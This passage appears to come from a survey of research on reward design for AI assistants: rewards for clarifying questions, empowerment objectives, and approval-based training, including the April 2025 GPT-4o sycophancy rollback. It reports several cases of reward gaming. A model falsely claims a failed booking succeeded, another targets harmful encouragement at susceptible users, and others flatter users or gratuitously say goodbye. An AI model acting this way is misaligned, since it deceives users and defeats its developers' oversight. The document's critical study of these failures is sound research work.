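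This tendency depends heavily on the model. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same method, asked clarifying questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 77.4. The Qwen version also rarely asked for clarification on ordinary trivia questions (5.6% in one set and 9.4% in another) and answered them about as well as the original model.

The researchers trained each version only once, and some of the differences in F1 between bonus sizes are probably due to chance. With bonuses of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, F1 was 73.6, 70.2, 79.5 and 70.3, and it would be strange for F1 to fall, rise and fall again as the bonus grows. If chance can move F1 by several points, the 5 points that information gain added to the full method are less certain than they look. The bonus's effect on asking is much more certain, since the model asked about 17.1% of ambiguous requests without a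 bonus and at least 68% with each of the three bonus sizes.

Comparisons with other methods are even less exact. The paper claims a new record on PACIFIC, above the 72.6 scored by a method called SGP, but SGP's score comes from a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear requests. A version of SGP that knew which requests were ambiguous scored 78.7.

CIGAsk also did well when trained separately on two other datasets. On Abg-CoQA, the short-story questions that Wu and colleagues used to test CollabLLM, F1 rose from 63.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 72.4. On AmbigNQ, where 79% of the questions are ambiguous, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 10.9% to 51.1%. The large gain makes sense, because asking helps more when most requests have several readings and a guess is much more likely to be wrong.

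Freezing the model that measures the gain also appears to matter. When the model being trained scored its own questions, F1 fell to 60.7 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. The paper attributes this to a scoring standard that shifts with every update, so the same question can earn a different reward from one step to the next.

### AskBench: a checklist of missing details

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward questions using a checklist of what the user left out. To build their benchmark, AskBench, they had a language model remove important details from existing test questions and record each detail as a checklist item. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis based on his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The vague version mentions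 only a patient with chest pain and an ECG. The checklist contains the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of the ECG.

During training, an LLM judge reads each message and assigns a reward.

| Stage | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Gathering information | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
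| Gathering information | Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Gathering information | Asks about every item | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The checklist lets a developer see exactly which detail a model failed to ask for, but it treats every item as equally important. A doctor who asked only for the patient's age would earn 0.8, the same as one who asked only for the ECG reading that decides the diagnosis. CIGAsk would reward them differently because it measures how much each reply helps with the answer.

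The steps in the reward could also encourage odd habits. A question that covers all four items earns 1.0, but four separate questions earn 3.2 if training adds up the rewards across turns. If training scores each turn separately, the best message covers everything at once. A 30-item questionnaire would then earn the maximum as long as it included the four items on the checklist, because only a message that touches none of them counts as a bad question. The benchmark's measure of unnecessary questions wouldn't catch this either, because it counts questions asked after the assistant has obtained everything on the list.

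The second half of AskBench has 400 more test conversations, in which the user supplies all the facts but adds a confident mistake, such as a wrong step in a calculation. The checklist then contains the claims that the assistant should correct. This is useful because a user who is wrong about something won't think to mention it when the assistant asks what is missing. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards and report better accuracy, checklist coverage and efficiency, including on subjects outside the training data.

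### A separate model that only asks questions

The methods so far train one model both to ask questions and to answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small second model, the clarifier, only to ask questions. It works alongside an agent that serves shop or airline customers in τ-Bench, a simulated environment. Each time the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, the clarifier reads the result and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

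The reward resembles CIGAsk's, but it concerns the customer's goal and not a short answer:

*r* = average log *p*(word of the goal | conversation with question and reply) − average log *p*(word of the goal | conversation before the question)

The average is taken over the tokens (roughly, words) in a written description of what the customer wants. Averaging keeps long descriptions from earning larger rewards just for their length. If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes, so the reward is 0. The formula doesn't account for the customer's time, so a question that helps even slightly earns a higher reward than silence.

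The clarifier learned to exploit an early weakness in this setup. The simulated customer was helpful enough to reveal its whole goal in response to a vague question, so vague questions earned high rewards. Deng and colleagues replaced this customer with a strict one that gives a detail only when the question is specific and relevant. CIGAsk's simulated user follows a similar rule and answers "Can you provide more details?" by asking what exactly the assistant needs. The strictness makes training work, but the reward favours precise questions partly because the simulator gives details only in response to them, whereas a real customer might answer a general question very well.

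Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier, based on Qwen3-1.7B, on shop conversations and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The clarifier's questions count as steps.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 24.2 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 28.1 |
| Trained on an LLM judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 29.6 |
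| Trained on belief after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 29.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 25.1 |

The clarifier trained on information gain asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training, and was the only one that helped in both the shop and airline settings. Deng and colleagues report that it improved the success rate by an average of 3.7% across five agents, with 0.3 extra steps. The judge-trained clarifier helped as much in the shop, but with the airline it did worse than having no clarifier, even though the judge presumably rated its questions highly. This supports rewarding questions for their effect on the task.

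The differences are small, though. An improvement of 3 points on 50 airline tasks is one or two more completed tasks per run, averaged over three runs. One comparison in the table also suggests that chance plays a large part. The "Belief after the reply only" reward leaves out the second half of the formula, the belief before the question. Training compares several questions asked at the same point in a conversation, so that belief is the same for all of them and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. According to the printed formulas, this reward and the full one should therefore train the model identically, but their average success rates differ by 5 points, twice the improvement over having no clarifier. Either the program treated the two cases differently in some other way, perhaps in how it scored silence, or two runs of the same method can differ by that much.

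Deng and colleagues also used the clarifier to measure its own information gain during training, which worked badly with CIGAsk. They didn't compare this with using a frozen version, so it may have worsened their results too.

### What each reward has to know in advance

Most of these rewards depend on a record of what the user wanted or what the right answer was, although all of them come from the conversation turn by turn, as the intrinsic rewards in CollabLLM do.

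| Reward | What it measures | What the developer must already have |
|---|---|---|
| CURIO, true type | Rise in belief about the user's type | A list of types and each user's true type |
| CURIO, entropy | Fall in uncertainty about the type | A list of types |
| CIGAsk | Rise in the likelihood of the answer, and whether asking was needed | The correct answer and a label for ambiguity |
| AskBench | Missing details or false claims that the assistant addresses | A checklist and the correct answer |
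| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | Rise in the likelihood of the goal | A full description of the goal |

The ambiguity label is probably the easiest of these to replace. The CIGAsk paper suggests sampling several answers to a request and treating it as ambiguous if they differ in meaning. That would work for the question about the two years, where a model might give either figure, but not when the model makes the same assumption every time, as with the assistant that always writes an essay.

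The need for a correct answer is harder to remove. A developer with records of real conversations could treat the document that the user finally accepted as the correct answer, then calculate which replies had made it more likely. Nobody would have to know the goal in advance, and the method could even cover users who worked out what they wanted during the conversation. But like any success test written at the end, it would accept goals that came from the assistant. If the assistant asked "Shall I make it a funny speech?" and the user shrugged and agreed, the question would be credited with a large information gain about a result it had caused.

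## Empowerment: rewarding help without a stated goal

CIGAsk and similar methods can score a question only if someone has recorded the right answer. Other researchers don't specify a goal and instead reward an assistant for increasing how much the user can bring about. They call this empowerment and measure it by how strongly the user's actions influence what happens later.

### A hall with four doors

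*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want door B. A robot that tried to increase the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening door A would not increase their empowerment because it is too small for them, and neither would opening door D, because it leads to the same place as C.

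The empowerment of a person in state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*a*; *s*′ | *s*)

where *a* is a sequence of the person's actions and *s*′ is the state that follows. *I* is the mutual information, which is the uncertainty about *s*′ minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what they want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 for a single agent acting alone.

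If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. With every door shut, the person can only stay in the hall, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening door B raises this to 1 bit, and opening B and C raises it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The person still has to choose a door and walk through it. Empowerment is attractive when a user hasn't formed a goal yet, because open doors are useful even before the person decides where to go.

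### From block puzzles to a cooking game

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The table compares this assistant over 100 trials with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
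|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. Assistants that used empowerment avoided this failure, but they were slower than assistants that inferred the goal correctly.

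Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the controls. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations, measured how widely the lander's final positions varied, and added this measure to the copilot's reward as a bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with the bonus, compared with 17% with one trained without it. Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, so empowerment only supplemented the reward for task success. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

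The approximation also worked badly in more complex settings. On grids with five or more blocks, it helped less than an assistant moving at random, according to Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They replaced empowerment with "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of what the person actually does instead of the most they could do:

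*E* = average of Σₜ *γ*ᵗ × *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

Here *s*⁺ is a randomly chosen later state and *γ* is a discount factor. The method learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's current action, and rewards the assistant by the difference:

*r* = log *p*(later state | current state and action) − log *p*(later state | current state)

CIGAsk's information gain has the same form, but it needs the correct answer where this formula uses whatever happens later.

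Myers and colleagues tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated human cook, but didn't test it with people. The method scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in the three kitchens, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for a random assistant and 36.7, 5.7 and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' approximation.

### How Empower decides where to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer:

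1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate how likely each following token is, given the code before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole stretch so far.
4. End the stretch just before its probability falls below a threshold.
5. Fine-tune the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the code before the cut.

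The threshold is 2^−*η*, and the developer chooses *η*. In the simulated experiments *η* was 0.32, so a stretch had to be at least 80% likely.

| Next piece of code | Its probability | Probability of the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|
| range | 98% | 98% |
| ( | 99% | 97% |
| n | 90% | 87% |
| ): | 95% | 83% |
| if | 30% | 25% |

The assistant would learn to finish the line and stop. What happens inside the loop is a real choice, and the programmer makes it.

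Empower uses supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement fine-tuning. It uses empowerment only to decide how much of an existing program the assistant imitates, and it doesn't score the assistant's own output. It therefore needs no stated goal, user ratings or simulated conversations during training. In the experiments, however, a language model had written the existing programs, with one attempted solution to each of 4,138 programming problems.

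The connection with empowerment is also loose. The next token's influence on the future can't be greater than the uncertainty about that token, so predictable code gives the programmer little influence and the assistant may as well write it. But unpredictable code doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. Whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict, and Empower would stop there even though the choice makes no difference to what the program does.

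### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. A large language model played the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens of its own. The main supervised baseline, SFT-20, trained the assistant to write the next 20 tokens and stop. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

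| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Untrained | SFT-20 | Empower | Increase over SFT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.6 | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 17.8 | 107% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 8.6 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 9.7 | 28.2 | 191% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 16.7 | 21.8 | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 16.1 | 14.5 | 24.9 | 72% |

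The abstract reports that Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a supervised baseline. This relative increase doesn't match the published results, which show an average increase of about 107% over SFT-20 across all six pairings. The closest figure to 192% comes from a single pairing, in which success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%, or 18.5 percentage points.

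SFT-20 is a weak baseline too, since it did worse than the untrained assistant in four of the six pairings. Empower's average increase over the untrained assistant is about 84%. The gain is still large and consistent, but some of it may come from interfering less with the programmer. The simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the program, so accepting one bad suggestion could ruin the solution. The published results don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much the assistants helped compared with having no assistant.

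Ellis and colleagues also scored the results with a measure that counts the programmer's effort. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A token written counts five times as much as a token read, which reflects the difference in time better than CollabLLM's equal penalty does. Someone who reads 500 tokens and writes 200 to reach a correct program scores 0.86. Failures score zero, so giving up early never raises the score. Empower had the best score in all six pairings, although its training didn't use this measure.

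### The study with 18 people

In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (*p* = 0.015, one-sided). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.6 compared with 12.9).

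Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the untrained assistant about 333. At those acceptance rates, people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. The study therefore shows that people preferred an assistant that interrupted less, but it doesn't report whether they solved more of the problem with it. They had also spent up to 25 minutes on the task before using either assistant, so they probably knew what they wanted to write.

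After a pilot, the researchers set a different threshold for this study, an *η* of 4, which allows any stretch that is at least 6.25% likely. In the loop example, the assistant would also write "if", a choice that the version in the simulations left to the programmer. The gains in the simulations and the preferences in the study therefore come from assistants with very different levels of caution.

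### When the user wants fewer options

Pursuing a goal often means giving up other options. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that protected the family's options would discourage them from having the child.

Their main reply is a theorem that higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for a person's average reward, provided that the person tends to choose actions that bring more reward and the method looks far enough ahead. The average is taken over goals spread evenly across every possible state, so the guarantee doesn't cover a particular family with particular goals. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable.

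Some users also want the task finished for them. Du and colleagues describe a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects, where a robot could clear a path or carry the person through. The better choice depends on the person. An assistant that stops at each decision suits a programmer who can make those decisions, but someone who asked for a wedding speech because they find writing difficult would get the easy phrases and still have to write the rest. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, since inference did better when the likely goals were few and known.

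Empower relies entirely on a model's predictions to identify what counts as a decision. Of the 100 users who asked for something about their grandmother's life, 40 wanted an essay. If the model predicted an essay with 40% probability, the version from the simulations would learn to leave that choice to the user, while the version from the human study could learn to start writing one. If the model wrongly predicted an essay with 95% probability, both versions would learn to start one. Common mistakes are also predictable, and the programs used to train Empower included incorrect ones. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems and expect that everyday code may need a more reliable estimator.

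Helping one person can also leave others with less influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in 400 small grid puzzles that include a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted randomly, one that empowered the user reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goal was no safer, reducing the bystander's influence in 49% to 96% of layouts. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander often did better, but the user reached fewer goals.

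### Influence over the wrong things

A more basic criticism is that a person can have a lot of influence over things they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three steps. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. At each step the person can flip a switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. There are then 13 possible histories (four goals at three possible times, or no goal), or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore block the goals and leave the switches free.

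Effective empowerment would probably avoid this mistake. A person who only pursued the four goals would never touch the switches, so their actual behaviour would have no influence there. But effective empowerment has a related weakness. Suppose an assistant writes a speech for every user who asks for an essay, and an essay for every user who asks for a speech. Users' requests still completely determine the result, so a measure of influence gives this assistant the same score as one that does what users ask. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no measure that stays the same when the goals swap places can guarantee that people get what they want.

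Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring a person's power by the goals they could attain:

power = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*

*C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they pursued it, discounted for delay. They suggest *ζ* = 2, which favours reliable success at a few goals over uncertain success at many. An assistant that could produce an essay, a speech or a poem on request, each with 90% reliability, would give the user log₂(3 × 0.9²), or about 1.3 bits. The assistant that swapped essays and speeches would score lower, because users could not get either by asking for it.

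The proposal is theoretical so far. It requires a set of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue each one, though the assistant doesn't need to know which goal a user has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an assistant maximising this kind of power could game the choice of which goals to count.

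## User approval as a reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

A company with a popular chatbot has a signal that is much easier to collect than empowerment, because some of its users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings come from the people who have the goals, and the company doesn't need a record of what those goals are. A user who wanted an essay about her grandmother and got a speech can show her disappointment with one click. But a rating records only whether the user liked the reply, and people also like replies that tell them they are right.

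In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when that was dishonest or bad for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What the update changed

OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The longer post explains that ChatGPT's models train on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users.

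Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not disclose what that signal measured or how much weight the ratings had.

A signal can lose influence even if nobody reduces its weight. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, so the honest reply leads by 0.2. A new signal based on ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With a weight of 0.2, the new signal reduces the honest reply's lead by 0.08, and with any weight above 0.5 the flattering reply wins. Three changes of that 0.08 size would each look harmless alone, but together they would put the flattering reply ahead.

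### Why the release went ahead

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, and ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Results on the test questions were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tested it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It launched the model based on the users' reactions despite the staff's concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

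The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure users' reactions partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If flattery raises ratings, a flattering model does well on both the reward and the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

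OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to change how it uses feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings.

### What OpenAI established and what it conjectured

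| Reported as fact | Offered as a belief or early assessment |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | The ratings probably amplified the sycophancy |
| Each change had looked beneficial individually | The changes may have caused the problem in combination |
| Most test results and users' reactions were good | The changes weakened the primary reward signal |
| Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases | |

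In its earlier, shorter account, OpenAI was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated that explanation. The later, more cautious account is the better guide because OpenAI acknowledged in it that several things changed at once. To find out what the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them, and it reported no such comparison.

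### Changing only the weight on approval

Meta has published an experiment of roughly that kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to users' approval. They measured approval by the "Love" reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a chatbot's reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a model on a million past replies to predict hearts and used its predictions as the approval part of the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

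| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction reports an increase in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But the version with that increase scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and safety declined in both versions trained on hearts. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, so it is unclear how noticeable a 16% drop would be to users. The 28% increase amounts to fewer than three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

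The goodbyes are a clear case of reward gaming. Users had often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so past replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report no visible gaming at the lower weight, although "bye" became almost three times as common there too. In one of their examples from the lower-weight version, the model answers a greeting by telling the user it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

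Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. The lost questions included routine offers such as "How can I help you further?", so useful clarifying questions may not have become rarer. The drop is still a bad sign for vague requests, where a model may need to ask what the user wants.

### Users who reward bad advice

GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious enough that users complained within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few people would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced such models in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

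In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In another setting, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a small group, which the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings to encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

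Suppose 2% of users are gameable and reward encouragement, while the rest reward sensible advice. A reply earns 1 point if it suits the user's rating habits and 0 otherwise. Giving everyone sensible advice averages 0.98 points, and encouraging everyone averages 0.02. Only a model that tells the two groups apart can average 1, so training favours using cues about who the user is to target replies. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations from such a model would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

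Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks also missed the problem, scoring the model trained with 2% gameable users about the same as the original. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

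Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the prompts that made some of them gameable. Their experiments show what training can do if such people exist, but not how common they are. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users. Memory could in principle help a model identify them, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

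### Rewards for longer conversations and return visits

Few users press a rating button, but every user either continues a conversation or leaves. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used this behaviour as a reward on Chai Research's app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their method was weaker than reinforcement fine-tuning because it did not change the chatbot's weights. The chatbot generated several replies, usually four, and the app sent the one a reward model scored highest.

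Three versions of the reward were tried over 30 days. The table compares the chatbot using each version with the same chatbot without a reward model. A retry is a user's request for a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
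| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. This is hard to see from the abstract, where an increase of up to 70% in length "translates to" over 30% more retention. The version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that people who had very long sessions with Zo, an earlier chatbot, returned for fewer sessions, although this correlation doesn't show that the long sessions discouraged them from returning.

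Even a small reward for continuing can keep an agent from finishing a task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate stage on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long stretch without any. If the intermediate stage also earns a small reward, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for each extra turn would stop receiving that reward if it finished the wedding speech.

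Meta's more recent work gives users' behaviour a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement was the stated goal, but the main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The researchers found signals from users too noisy to serve as the main training signal, even after extensive filtering. They used only two, predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

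In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains are closer to a measure of success for a product meant as entertainment than for an assistant that gives advice, but they don't show whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when pursuing only some of the things people value leaves them worse off overall. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot keeps increasing a proxy reward that counts only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its minimum, because if one were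 still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little more of it to raise the proxy further.

To apply this to a chatbot, suppose that a reply's value is its approval plus its accuracy, and that the reward counts only approval. Suppose also, as in one of the paper's examples, that the squares of these two attributes can't add up to more than 100.

| Approval | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
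| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Total value rises at first, so the reward would look sound in an early check. Total value then falls well below its starting point while approval keeps improving.

The main theorem is stronger: optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much must be closed and bounded.) At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the table, accuracy cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage. Finally, the robot must keep optimizing the same proxy until it approaches the highest possible score.

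These assumptions fit a chatbot trained only on approval better than they fit GPT-4o. People often like accurate replies, and accuracy and approval conflict mainly when the user is mistaken or wants support for a bad idea. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o for a finite time and included correctness in the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value can grow if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, or if people revise the proxy often enough as the world changes. OpenAI's rollback was a crude revision of this kind. It depended on people noticing a decline that had not shown up in the A/B test ratings.

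### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A reward that includes accuracy can still fail if it gives accuracy too little weight. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also covers this case, because it calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of behaviours, the proxy favours one and the true reward favours the other. Leaving something out doesn't always make a proxy hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. If it is rewarded for only two of the rooms, it will never prefer a worse result, but if it is rewarded only for the attic, it will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen.

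Such exceptions disappear once an agent can mix its actions in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every possible behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. The reason is easiest to see with three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Approval | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and tactful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
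| Flattering and partly wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

Approval and true value rank the three replies in the same order, but they can rank mixtures of those replies differently. A model that always flatters averages 0.9 on approval and 0.4 on value, while one that is correct half the time and useless the other half averages 0.5 on both. Rewarding approval therefore favours the flattering model, although the other is more valuable. Such mixtures are possible because language models choose their words by probability. If a model had to give the same kind of reply every time, it would have only three possible behaviours, and approval would rank them correctly.

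A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour in practice, and Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict. Nearly every reward a developer could write is hackable by that definition, including one for accuracy alone, so the theorem gives no reason to single out approval.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the model that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting model. User approval could easily meet the correlation requirement and still be hackable, because training can produce replies unlike the ones used to measure the correlation.

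### Approval as one signal among several

Approval can arguably remain useful evidence if developers limit its influence or combine it with other signals. OpenAI still considers ratings informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 also gives this view some support. It received 9.7% more hearts, but its helpfulness score was 4% lower.

GPT-4o is a difficult case for this defence because OpenAI had already combined the ratings with other rewards. When a developer simply adds rewards together, enough approval can make up for any loss of accuracy. If the reward instead counted approval only for replies that scored at least 0.7 on the primary signal, the flattering reply in the earlier example, which scored 0.6, would gain nothing from approval. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule, in which hearts count only when helpfulness is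 high, but they haven't tested it.

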